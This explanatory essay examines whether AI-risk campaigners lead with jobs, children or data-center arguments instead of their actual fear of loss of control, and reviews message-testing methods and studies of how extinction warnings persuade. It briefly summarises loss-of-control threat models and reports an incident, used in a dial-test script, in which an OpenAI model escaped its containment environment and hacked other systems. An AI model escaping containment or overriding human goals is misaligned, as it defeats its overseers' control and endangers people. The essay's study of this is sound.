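# Choosing AI risk arguments for persuasiveness rather than one's actual reasons

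## Reasons held and reasons given

People who want governments to restrain artificial intelligence (AI) cite lost jobs, harm to children, rivalry with China, biological weapons, the water and power that data centers use, and the chance that AI systems will escape human control and kill everyone. Some campaigners care far more about that last danger than about the rest, yet lead with another reason because they expect it to persuade more people. Critics call this manipulation, while defenders see it as the ordinary political practice of starting from what the audience already cares about.

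Ruth, a hypothetical activist, campaigns for a law that would require companies to have a government license to train the most powerful AI models. She wants the law because she fears loss of control, meaning AI systems that act against human interests in ways people can no longer correct. In one week she has to speak to a union branch, a Republican senator and a student.

The union branch may be wary of Ruth's fear. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) argues that the dangers are real, but reports that many on the left call alarm about AI's power "criti-hype", an exaggeration that benefits Big Tech. Layoffs look like the safer subject. The Trump administration has attacked effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources and a source of much AI safety work, for promoting AI "doom", Forlini reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe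 philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (2026). So with the senator, Ruth thinks of opening with China or bioweapons. She can simply tell the student what she thinks. Groups that share her fear already do this in public. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that they recruit content creators to warn that rogue AI could wipe out humankind.

Ruth need not say anything false in any of the three meetings, so describing what she does requires more exact terms than "lie". An advocate's *actual reason* is the consideration that moves them, without which they would stop pressing the demand. A *lead argument* is the argument they put first or most often to a given audience. A *substitute argument* is a lead argument that is not the advocate's actual reason, whether or not they think it true. Ruth's speech about layoffs is a substitute argument even if every word in it is correct, but the same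 speech would not be one if it came from a union economist who campaigns because of layoffs.

### The usual arguments

The jobs argument is that AI will replace workers faster than new work appears. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), a tech founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says AI is now the leading reason companies give for cutting jobs in America. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026), the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng objects that firms that hired too many people during the pandemic now blame AI for their layoffs.

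The argument from children mostly concerns chatbots that act as friends or partners. According to the founder's post, 72% of American teenagers have used one, and Character.AI, the largest such platform, faced lawsuits tied to teenagers' deaths and barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

People who cite competition with China want Washington to keep advanced chips and models from a rival. This argument is awkward for anyone who also wants to slow AI development, because opponents of regulation cite the same rivalry as a reason to hurry. The bioweapons argument is that AI could give a small group the skill to make a pathogen that once required a trained team.

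Opposition to data centers is local. Residents complain about water use, electricity bills and noise. By the founder's count, more than 800 community groups in 49 US states are organizing against projects.

Loss of control is the most general of the six and the hardest to picture. AI systems might develop their own goals and override ours, or people might gradually hand over decisions until nobody can follow or reverse them. This is the usual route to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Harms involving jobs, children and data centers are near-term, meaning they are already happening or expected soon.

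Until September 2026, much of the public backlash against AI centered on tangible problems such as lost jobs, deepfakes and power bills, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, quit and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. Advocates can therefore open with either the tangible problems or the danger to people's lives, and some organizations now test rival messages on sample audiences before choosing.

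### The counterfactual test

One way to test whether an argument is someone's actual reason for wanting a policy is to ask whether they would still want it if the argument were refuted to their satisfaction. If an economist convinced Ruth that AI will create more jobs than it destroys, she would cut the passage about jobs from her union speech but keep asking for the license. If engineers convinced her that they can keep any AI system under control, she would stop campaigning.

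Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, described a well-known earlier version of this idea in *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008). People who dismissed his views often gave as their reason that he had no PhD. Yudkowsky doubted that this was their real reason, because the same people did not raise it when he wrote about human rationality, where he had no PhD either. He also expected that if he earned one, they would next ask for tenure at a major university. He gives the example of Eric Drexler, who took such an objection at face value. When people demanded technical detail about nanotechnology, Drexler spent six years producing it and earned a doctorate at the end. As far as Yudkowsky had heard, the people who had demanded the detail did not change their minds.

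A listener who mistakes a substitute argument for the actual reason can waste effort in the same way. The senator might spend a year on a retraining fund for displaced workers and then find that Ruth still wants her license.

Yudkowsky's "true reason" differs a little from an actual reason as defined here. He meant the causes that were decisive when someone first rejected the idea, while the counterfactual test concerns what supports the demand now. Ruth may have begun to worry because of a film she saw at fifteen but now rely on published experiments, so showing her that the film was silly would change nothing.

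A harder problem is that people hold several reasons at once, with different weights. Suppose advocates campaign only if their reasons add up to 5 or more on an invented scale. Ruth gives loss of control 6, jobs 2 and children 1. Without jobs she has 7 left and carries on, but without loss of control she has 3 left and stops. A colleague gives 6 to loss of control and 6 to jobs. He would carry on if either one were removed, so testing one argument at a time gives the absurd result that nothing moves him. The test can be repaired by counting an argument among a person's actual reasons if some group of their reasons would be enough to keep them campaigning with it but not without it. Jobs passes for the colleague because it is enough by itself. It fails for Ruth because adding it never brings a group of her other reasons from below 5 to 5 or more.

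### One demand, many reasons

Advocates also differ from one another, even those who would all say that they worry about AI safety. After a conference in January 2019 the researcher Richard Ngo sorted the attendees' reasons into six arguments, each of which a person could believe without believing the others. Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) is by now a historical document, but the list shows how far apart the reasons lay:

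1. A superintelligent system that pursues any imperfectly specified goal will seize control in order to achieve it.
2. Nobody knows how to make an AI system try to do what its designers intend, even when they know exactly what they want.
3. Competition will hand the economy to AI systems whose decisions people cannot follow or correct.
4. No human being is safe with absolute power, so an AI system that faithfully carries out one person's values is dangerous too.
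5. People will misuse AI, for weapons or for permanent tyranny, or will cause disasters with it by accident.
6. AI will change the world so much that steering it must be worth some effort, whatever the details.

The person who held the second argument could relax if convinced that engineers can make AI do exactly what its owner says. The same belief might make the person who held the fifth worry more, because a tyrant could then rely on the AI.

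Ngo took the variety of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. He warned that when people in a field keep the same conclusion but change their reasons for it, they may be reasoning toward what they already want to believe. But he also offered a comparison, which he credited to the researcher Beth Barnes. Someone who worried about nuclear weapons before they existed might have feared deliberate use, an accident, political instability, or a chain reaction much larger than anyone expected. A movement motivated by all these fears would have looked confused, but its overall concern would have been sound.

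Ng respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, but he sees an "anti-AI coalition" that maneuvers from one argument to the next, and he asks whether its position is consistent. That is a fair question to ask a person or a single organization, but a coalition's prominent arguments can change without any member changing theirs, because different members are talking.

The 2025 open letter against superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, had a broad coalition behind it. In the letter, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and, as CBS News reported, the conservative commentators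 Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the chance of human extinction as his reason for signing, but that doesn't show why Bannon signed.

People who talk about present harms may be giving their actual reason rather than hiding a fear of extinction. One reader replied to the founder's forum post that extinction risk was massively overblown. He said he would not join a movement devoted to it but would join one about the harms already visible. If he argued from extinction risk, he would be replacing his actual reason with one he doesn't believe.

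### Degrees of the gap

An advocate can depart from the actual reason in milder and graver ways. Here is Ruth in five of them.

1. Reordering reasons she holds. She tells the union: "AI is already taking your members' jobs, and one day we may not be able to control it at all."
2. Stressing a minor reason. She tells the senator: "We need this license because chatbots are hurting children." She believes it and cares about it, but would never have taken up the campaign for it.
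3. Using an argument she thinks weak. She tells a town meeting: "That data center will drain your wells." She has read the figures and doubts it.
4. Staying silent about the actual reason. She tells the union: "This license would give working people a say over AI." She leaves an hour later without having mentioned loss of control.
5. Denying it. The senator asks whether this is about extinction, and she answers: "No, only about jobs."

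She can do several of these at once, and doing the second usually means doing the fourth too. All five involve a substitute argument, but calling an argument a substitute doesn't imply that using it is wrong. Choosing what to emphasize is not in itself one of the five. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, talks mainly about AI's dangers. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, she defends this by saying that she is talking about the issue she considers most serious. Her picture of AI may be one-sided, but she gives the reason she actually holds.

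Some people openly defend reordering their arguments. The founder's post recommends that campaigners start with data centers, children and jobs while keeping catastrophic risk as a goal, in the hope that people who first hear about a near-term harm will go on to learn about the rest. If they do, it is hard to see what they have lost.

People disagree mainly about whether it is honest to stay silent about one's main reasons, which often goes with emphasizing minor ones. Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour wrote in 2023 about people in AI safety who privately wanted all progress toward human-level AI to stop but publicly supported something milder. They argued that hiding a belief in ways that predictably lead others to believe false things is lying, whatever the intention. These people hid a policy preference, but the same argument applies to hiding reasons. One reader replied that such conduct may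 mislead but isn't what people generally mean by a lie, and that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 as long as they don't misstate their preference elsewhere. Neither side disputes that denying one's actual reasons is wrong. Nearly everyone condemns it, and even the tacticians whom Leahy and Alfour attack say they avoid outright lies.

People disagree about whether advocates should use an argument they find inconclusive but still worth a hearing. That differs from using a statistic they believe to be false. Andy Masley, a writer who fears advanced AI and is best known for correcting claims about data centers' water use, says people often ask why he does not just go along with them for the sake of AI safety. In a 2026 essay he answers that luring people in with numbers one knows to be wrong tricks them into positions they might not otherwise have taken. He knows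 of no AI safety group that does this. His sympathy for the field may bias his account, but a group that did this would want to quiet him more than anyone, and he reports that nobody senior in the field has ever asked him to stop.

### What counts as evidence about motives

Ruth's speech on layoffs and the union economist's sound the same to a listener. The two speakers would act differently if the facts about jobs changed, but a listener can rarely test this.

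Sometimes speakers could not say what their actual reasons are. The best-documented case is opposition to data centers. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *The American People Really Hate Data Centers* (2026) that 75% of Americans oppose data center development near them, and that a coal plant, which raises the death rate around it, now polls better. Arguments about tangible costs and benefits change only a few percent of opinions. When residents are told about cooling systems that recycle their water, they reply that they don't believe it. Mowshowitz concludes that water was not the true objection, and he doubts that people know what theirs is. They distrust AI, technology companies and big money, and they latch onto reasons. The reasons they give differ from the ones they hold, but nobody chose the arguments for their persuasiveness, so a mismatch alone is not evidence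 of strategy.

The strongest evidence of an advocate's actual reasons is what they said themselves, especially before they had anything to gain by saying it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, applies this standard to the suspicion that AI companies warn of extinction to raise their share prices or shut out competitors. He points to a record of a 2013 conversation in which Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, discussed the danger of superintelligence before he worked in technology. He also points to people who made sacrifices for their views, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. And he cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half of whom put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. The survey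 shows that people with no shares in AI companies often have the same fear, so a hidden motive is not needed to explain it, though the survey cannot show what any one executive believes. Amodei's early remarks are good evidence that the fear is sincere, but weaker evidence that commercial interest plays no part in when and how his company voices it now.

Internal documents are nearly as good as evidence of people's actual reasons, because their writers address colleagues rather than the public they hope to win over. Alexander cites a 2017 presentation in which an OpenAI adviser proposed to the company's executives that labs form a coalition to avert an arms race. A campaign memo that ranked arguments by their appeal would show that its writers chose arguments for persuasiveness. It would also have to reveal what the writers cared about to show that those arguments had replaced their actual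 reasons.

People often overestimate what funding shows about someone's reasons. Wang (2026), in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student-founded Stanford Review, describes a network of political committees, philanthropies and nonprofits with ties to effective altruism, and alleges a premeditated effort to win public support for an AI slowdown. Such ties can establish that people share a goal and coordinate. But donors give to those who already agree with them, and the other side has donors too. The founder's post mentions a $125 million super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums) aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The inference from who benefits is even weaker. Mowshowitz quotes the investor Paul Graham's reasoning that a well-organized Chinese government would fund opposition to American data centers, and therefore presumably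 does. Mowshowitz answers that governments often miss opportunities and that this movement does not need the money.

The remaining clue is a position that does not fit the stated reason. If a campaigner who cites only water use also opposes a data center that uses hardly any, water is probably not her real reason. But the mismatch may also be a mistake. Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on data centers in a single state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Someone who says they back such a ban because they fear extinction may have a hidden motive, or they may not have seen the estimate or may think it is wrong.

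The most direct way to find out someone's actual reasons is to ask. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), Struckman and Kupiec interviewed early signers of that year's open letter for a pause in AI development about why they had signed, and had each of them approve the account of their views. Yudkowsky also recommends asking, humbly, and warns that trying to psychoanalyze an opponent in public ruins a conversation very fast. The senator can ask Ruth whether she would drop the license if Congress solved the problem with jobs.

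## How message testing ranks arguments

Instinct would be a poor guide for Ruth in choosing between layoffs and chatbots. Political scientists asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict how well 172 messages on 21 political issues would persuade. The professionals did no better than laypeople, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024). Cosmos' *No-one is good at judging spin* reports that neither group did much better than chance. So campaigns that can afford it test their messages on sample audiences first.

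### From draft to advertisement

Message testing usually starts with the audience. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns for responsible AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries for *On the Razor's Edge* (2025). Its researchers asked fifteen questions, each pairing two opposed statements, and used the answers to sort respondents into twenty groups. They then picked out five whose members worried about some aspect of AI, or about their own jobs, and were unusually ready to take civic action. A campaigner learns from such a survey whom to address and what those people already worry about.

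Next, writers draft messages, usually several for each theme. On its website, the testing firm Swayable describes a campaign to mobilize Black voters that drafted messages about group identity, the power of Black people's votes, and issues such as healthcare and jobs, then tested them over several rounds. Ruth's drafts might include "AI is taking jobs faster than new ones appear" and "Nobody knows how to control the AI that companies are building." A quick ranking reduces a long list to a few messages. An experiment can then estimate whether those messages change anyone's mind, and the campaign pays to show the winner to the public.

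The agency M+R (2025) went through most of these steps for Feeding America, a network of food banks. It surveyed voters nationwide to find out who could be persuaded and from what angle, ran a series of tests on draft advertisements, and helped ten local food banks place the resulting advertisements in social and paid media, with a budget for reaching conservatives. The process is not specific to AI or to people who hide their reasons, since a food bank that tests its advertisements presumably does want to feed people.

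### Picking the best and the worst

MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) is a survey method for ranking a long list. Respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and the least compelling. This forces them to choose between messages, whereas on an ordinary rating scale a polite respondent can give everything 8 out of 10.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) uses message testing to find which arguments about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They wrote 18 messages, as similar in length as they could make them, with three for each of six themes: Children, Existential Risk, Inequality, Jobs, Mental Health and Weapons of Mass Destruction. They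 surveyed 1,063 people in the United States online on October 20 and 21, 2025, recruiting them through five panel providers with demographic quotas. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages chosen at random. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

The survey therefore displayed messages 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 times. Divided among 18 messages, that makes about 3,543 showings each, or a little over three per respondent. The simplest score for a message is

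(times picked best − times picked worst) ÷ times shown.

The score runs from −1, for a message that everyone picks as worst whenever it appears, to +1, for one that everyone picks as best. Suppose that an invented message about layoffs appeared 3,543 times, and respondents picked it as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times. Its score is (1,240 − 530) ÷ 3,543, or about +0.20. If people had picked at random, it would have been best and worst about 886 times each, for a score of about 0. Sampling error on the invented score is about 0.02 either way, or somewhat more because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Software often fits a more elaborate model to the same choices, but the simple score is also reasonable to use. Marley, Islam and Hawkins (2016), in *A formal and empirical comparison of two score measures for best–worst scaling*, found that a normalized version of it has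 a basis in the mathematical model behind MaxDiff.

Each question yields one best message and one worst, adding 1 to the first message's count and subtracting 1 from the second's. The best-minus-worst counts of the 18 messages must therefore sum to zero after all 15,945 questions. If the layoffs message has a count of +710, the other 17 total −710. Unless all the messages tie, some must end below zero, however good they are.

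In MaxDiff, respondents pick the best and worst messages from a set. This ranks the messages against each other, but it cannot show that the lowest one fails to persuade or that the highest one succeeds. For example, if asked to rate four messages out of 10, one respondent might give 9, 8, 8 and 7, and another might give the same messages 4, 3, 3 and 2. The first finds even the weakest message persuasive, while the second is barely interested in the strongest. Their MaxDiff answers would still be identical, because both pick the same best and worst.

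A message's rank also depends on which other messages are tested. If Ruth replaced the strong messages about jobs with dull ones about copyright, her extinction message would rank higher even though its wording stayed the same.

Sawtooth Software's *MaxDiff Analysis*, a guide from a company that makes survey tools, recommends a partial remedy, which is to add an item that stands for the status quo. Ruth could add "None of these would make me do anything." A message that regularly lost to that item would look weak, and one that beat it would have some strength even if it came last among the arguments. Another remedy is to ask about each statement separately. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 32% of American voters surveyed agreed, and 31% disagreed, with a passage by the investor Marc Andreessen that calls AI perhaps the best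 thing civilization has created. Because voters judged the passage on its own, replacing the other statements in the survey with better ones would not change those figures, apart from any effect of the order in which people read them.

### Jobs at the top, extinction at the bottom

In the Seismic test, Jobs had the highest average score of any theme, and Children also did very well. The three Children messages varied least in score, so the theme seemed to work almost regardless of wording. Weapons of Mass Destruction had a modest score. Respondents more often picked messages on Inequality, Mental Health and Existential Risk as the least persuasive, and Existential Risk came last overall.

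The abstract describes Existential Risk as the lowest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second-worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The authors write that people aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to Inequality. This seems to conflict with their statement that jobs and children won in every group, unless they mean only that Inequality did better with this age group than with others. People aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to Mental Health. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Women favored the Children messages more than men did, and people without children still ranked that theme second.

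Wording mattered as well. Respondents disliked one Mental Health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," so much that it lowered the whole theme's average. The other two messages averaged about zero, so if, for example, the therapist message scored −0.30, the theme would average −0.10. One unpopular message could also have lowered the average for Existential Risk, which had only three messages too. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that theme mattered more than tactic. They tried several tactics, including storytelling and appeals to consensus, and a plain statement of the risk did best for Jobs and Children. But three messages are a small sample of the ways to warn people that AI could kill them. They acknowledge that they could compare only a few messages, and they recommend more tests, including some with images.

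They also offer psychological explanations for the result: reminders of death make people defensive, people underestimate exponential growth, and people engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The authors concede that they are inferring this from research in other fields and have no direct experimental evidence that it applies to AI. The ranking would look the same if respondents simply found extinction implausible. A campaigner would want to know which explanation is right, because people who are defensive about death may need a gentler message, but people who don't believe in the danger need evidence.

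The scores also depend on when the survey was run. Respondents answered just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack, and the authors suspect that security worries had already raised the scores for weapons. The survey also took place eleven months before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put the danger to people's lives in the news.

The authors openly state that AI could cause human extinction and that they want policies to prevent it. In a footnote addressed to fellow members of the AI safety community, they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved "all" of them to act. They still recommend that campaigners begin with near-term harms, because they hope that rules adopted to address those harms will also reduce catastrophic risk.

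The authors conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public", which goes further than their data. They head the relevant part of the paper "Experimental validation", but they did not measure whether any message changed what respondents believed or did. All six themes may have done so, or none. The test supports only the conclusion that, with these 18 messages and in that week, Americans would have been more likely to pick a message about jobs or children than one about existential risk.

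### Tests with a control group

To find out whether a message persuades, researchers need to compare people who have read it with people who have not. In a randomized survey experiment, they randomly assign participants either to read the message or to join a control group that reads nothing or something irrelevant. Everyone then answers the same questions. Because random assignment makes the groups alike on average, the difference between their answers estimates the effect of the message.

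Suppose Ruth has 1,000 people read her message about layoffs and another 1,000 read about gardening, then asks everyone whether they support the license. If 54% of the first group and 50% of the second say yes, her best estimate is that the message adds 4 percentage points of support. But with groups of that size the margin of error is about plus or minus 4.4 points, so the true effect could be zero. To reduce the margin to 1 point, she would need roughly 19,200 people in each group, unless she used information about the participants to reduce the noise.

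*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through Swayable in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Several authors worked for Swayable, which sells such tests, but the paper used the company's complete archive, so campaigns could not withhold poor results. In 2018 the average advertisement for offices below the presidency moved vote choice by 2.3 points. In 2020 the average was 1.2 points for those offices and 0.8 for the presidency. The advertisements' effects differed from one another by only about half the average effect, typically half a point in the 2020 races below the presidency. That difference can still decide a close election, and in the paper's simulations the best campaigns spent over 10% of their media budget on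 experiments.

A control group can also show whether a message backfires. Grow Progress' *Rapid Message Testing*, a commercial service, sorts messages into five classes from "backlash" to "persuasive". MaxDiff only compares messages with each other, so it would still rank one first if every message on the list drove people away.

Random assignment makes rival versions of a message comparable even without an untreated group. In research for FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 online participants each read one of five definitions of AI, chosen at random. About 50 people read each definition, which is enough to detect a large difference in understanding but not an effect as small as a political advertisement's.

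MaxDiff is much cheaper, but it identifies the most persuasive messages only if the messages people call persuasive are the ones that persuade them. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 cases, found a correlation of .41 between how effective people judged messages to be and their attitudes. A correlation among people does not establish that ratings put the messages in the same order as their effects. For example, an eager listener might rate message A at 9 and message B at 8, and increase their support for a policy by 4 points after A and 5 after B. A reserved listener might rate A at 3 and B at 2, and shift by 1 point after A and 2 after B. The correlation between ratings and shifts across these four cases is nearly .9, even though both listeners rate A higher and B moves both of them more.

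Measured changes in attitude are better evidence than people's predictions of what would move them. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* draws on 317 studies and reports that messages' relative effectiveness was strikingly similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. If Ruth's experiment found that one message shifted attitudes more than another, she could reasonably expect it to produce more action too. But the finding concerns measured effects, so it doesn't support relying on predictions like those Seismic's respondents gave.

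### Dials and live advertisements

A dial test measures reactions to a whole script or speech. Participants turn a dial or move a slider to show their reaction from moment to moment, so the writer can see which sentences they responded to badly. *UK Compass*, a report on British attitudes to AI, used this method to test five policy messages on a scale from 0 to 100. The messages that scored best named someone responsible, a concrete consequence and a remedy. Hopeful messages with no plan did well while people were listening, but then "collapsed on reflection" and divided people by party, so the dial scores alone would have been misleading.

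The research firm Engagious tested scripts on AI risk with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script backed its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the writers replaced those warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped the closed environment meant to contain it and hacked others. They also swapped the claim that AI makes people dumber for the claim that it is dehumanizing, because users did not think AI was making *them* dumber.

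The new script did much better, and Engagious credits the incident. That is plausible, especially since many participants were horrified to hear about it. But the writers had also changed several other things, including openly admitting that the danger sounds like a Hollywood movie, and they had no control group. Focus groups are good at showing why people balk at an argument, but they are too small and too dependent on who is in the room to show how much it would change public opinion.

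A split test of live advertisements, often called an A/B test, measures behavior rather than survey answers. The campaign sends out two or more versions and counts clicks, sign-ups, donations or calls from people who weren't paid for their attention. The test's weakness is that the audiences may differ along with the messages. In 2025, the marketing firm IronLight sent identical texts to two audiences in Washington State, about 35,800 people in all, asking them to contact the governor about tax increases. According to IronLight's *F42 Washington Tax Hike SMS Campaign*, 2.7% responded in a group chosen for its likely views on tax, against 1.2% in a group chosen as partisan conservatives. If an advertising platform showed Ruth's jobs message to anxious office workers and her extinction message to bored teenagers, the click counts would partly measure the difference between the two audiences.

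A split test also counts only the people who respond. The other 97% or more might have been persuaded or annoyed, and the campaign cannot tell which.

### What the tests leave out

None of these methods checks whether a message is true. Ruth told the town meeting that a data center would drain the town's wells, though she doubted it herself. That claim could win a MaxDiff survey, raise support in an experiment and draw the most clicks, and there would still be no more reason to believe it. A campaign that cares about truth has to discard false messages before testing, because a high score would make them tempting to keep.

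Belief may not last, either. A campaign for a law may need people to stay persuaded for years, but Hewitt and colleagues questioned people immediately after they saw the advertisements, and they expect much smaller effects in the field. They also found that features that predicted an advertisement's success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020, so a message that tests well one year may no longer be the most persuasive when a bill comes to a vote.

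Most surveys don't measure whether people act on a message. Participants in Seismic's own focus groups cared deeply about jobs, its winning theme, but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. They might pick a message about layoffs as the most compelling and then sign up for a coding course rather than take political action. The founder's post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, describes a British trial that addressed this problem by ending with a real petition.

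Outside a survey, opponents respond to a campaign's arguments. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that the industry could dismiss a campaign about everyday harms as a moral panic. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that politicizing AI reduces its potential to mobilize people, an effect that a test of only one side's messages cannot detect. Engagious did test an optimistic script for the other side, and participants disbelieved many of its promises about health, food and the economy. But a campaign's real opponents will also test their scripts and drop the promises nobody believes.

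The argument people find most compelling may not lead them to support the policy the campaigner wants. Someone moved by layoffs may prefer a retraining fund to Ruth's license, and a survey that tests only messages won't record that preference. People can also support a policy without worrying about the risk used to argue for it. In the first round of Engagious' groups, participants supported six proposed policies, including government testing of AI systems and a switch to turn them off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

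Respondents also judge a message without knowing how the sender chose it. The union branch would hear about layoffs from Ruth, who might later have to explain that this message was the best of her 18 drafts and that something else worries her more. An experiment could test this by adding a group whose members read the message about jobs, learn how and why she picked it, and then say whether they support her license and would believe her next time.

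## Whether warnings of extinction persuade the public less

Ruth would not need her speech about layoffs if her speech about extinction worked just as well. Advocates who lead with substitute arguments usually assume that warnings of extinction are less persuasive, and they can cite the Seismic survey, in which Existential Risk ranked last. But that ranking doesn't show how hearing a warning of extinction affects people.

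A warning of extinction can affect people's attention, beliefs, priorities or actions. A nurse who sees Ruth's warning on her phone might stop to read it, come to think the danger more likely, start to weigh it against rent and hospital staffing when she votes, or call her senator. Any of these can happen without the next, so "extinction doesn't work" may be true of one and false of another.

### What one reading does to belief

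In 2024 two researchers polled about 570 Americans for AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an exercise they describe as small and scrappy. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated the probability again. One argument was a dummy, which said under the same alarming heading as the others that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

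In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. If people were equally likely to move up or down, a gap that wide would occur by chance about one time in fourteen. The shift is small, but so were the effects of the campaign advertisements in the Swayable archive, although votes and probabilities are measured on different scales.

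The dummy argument, which was about music, is more troubling. It ranked third from the bottom at raising estimates, ahead of two serious arguments about the fate of humanity, but participants rated it the third most compelling of all. Each argument had only about 45 readers, so much of this may be noise, but it is another reason not to assume that the messages people call compelling are the ones that change their minds.

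Counterarguments made a bigger difference than the choice of argument. In the first round, the researchers printed objections under each argument, and of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. A split this uneven would happen by chance about one time in 80. When the researchers removed the objections in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Ruth's audiences will hear objections, so the later rounds probably overstate how persuasive the message would be.

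The argument from expert opinion did worst. The text cited experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, but participants' own estimates already averaged 24%. A reader of the post suggested, plausibly, that the experts' lower estimate may have reassured them.

Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, got a much more positive result by asking a different question. He gave 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives, one of four short texts on AI risk and then asked whether reading it had changed their level of concern. 79% said they were more concerned. AI Impacts had instead asked its participants for a number twice, and a fifth of them gave a higher number the second time. Wilson had no control group and took no measurement beforehand, and people who have just read a warning at a researcher's request can guess which answer he hopes for. On his scale, which ran from −1 for "less concerned"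 to 3 for "much more concerned", a story about gradually losing control of AI scored highest at 1.88, and a text about AI systems taking their goals too literally scored lowest at 1.24. With 25 readers for each text, that difference could easily be due to chance.

A longer encounter with the argument may be more persuasive. At Harvard on March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, using objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared the answers of 89 people who filled in the same anonymous survey before and after the event. Their average estimate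 of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 kept them the same.

Newcomers to the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimates, and 2 lowered them.

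Estimates rose even though Kestin raised objections, the opposite of what happened in AI Impacts' first round. The obvious difference is that Soares was there to answer the objections. But the audience had come to an evening event about a book with that title, and already thought the odds were about even. The study had no control group, one of its two authors was the speaker, and the second survey came straight after the event, when people may have felt some pressure to agree.

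In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, they gave some participants a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and other severe harms. The 97 people whose answers they kept thought worse of AI's effect on society afterward and had less confidence that testing could make it safe.

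The researchers report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors, which express how much more probable the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for AI's effect on society and 37 for safety testing. These factors don't measure how large the shifts were. The result was inconclusive on loss of control, the outcome closest to Ruth's fear, perhaps partly because the researchers asked about it with different statements before and after. They also found evidence, in this small group, of little or no change in whether people expected AI to replace human workers, although critics sometimes worry that talk of catastrophe distracts people from nearer harms.

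The FrameWorks Institute published results from much larger experiments in May 2026. In three waves between July 2022 and March 2023, its researchers assigned 7,867 American adults to read either a short message or, as a control, nothing. The messages explained what AI is and how it reproduces society's biases. The experiments did not test warnings of extinction, so the results do not support advocates who cite them as a reason to avoid the subject.

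People usually respond a little to the extinction argument, and perhaps a good deal if the subject is new to them and someone spends an hour on it. It is harder to say whether they respond less to it than to an argument about jobs, because none of these studies compared the two.

### A real incident in the script

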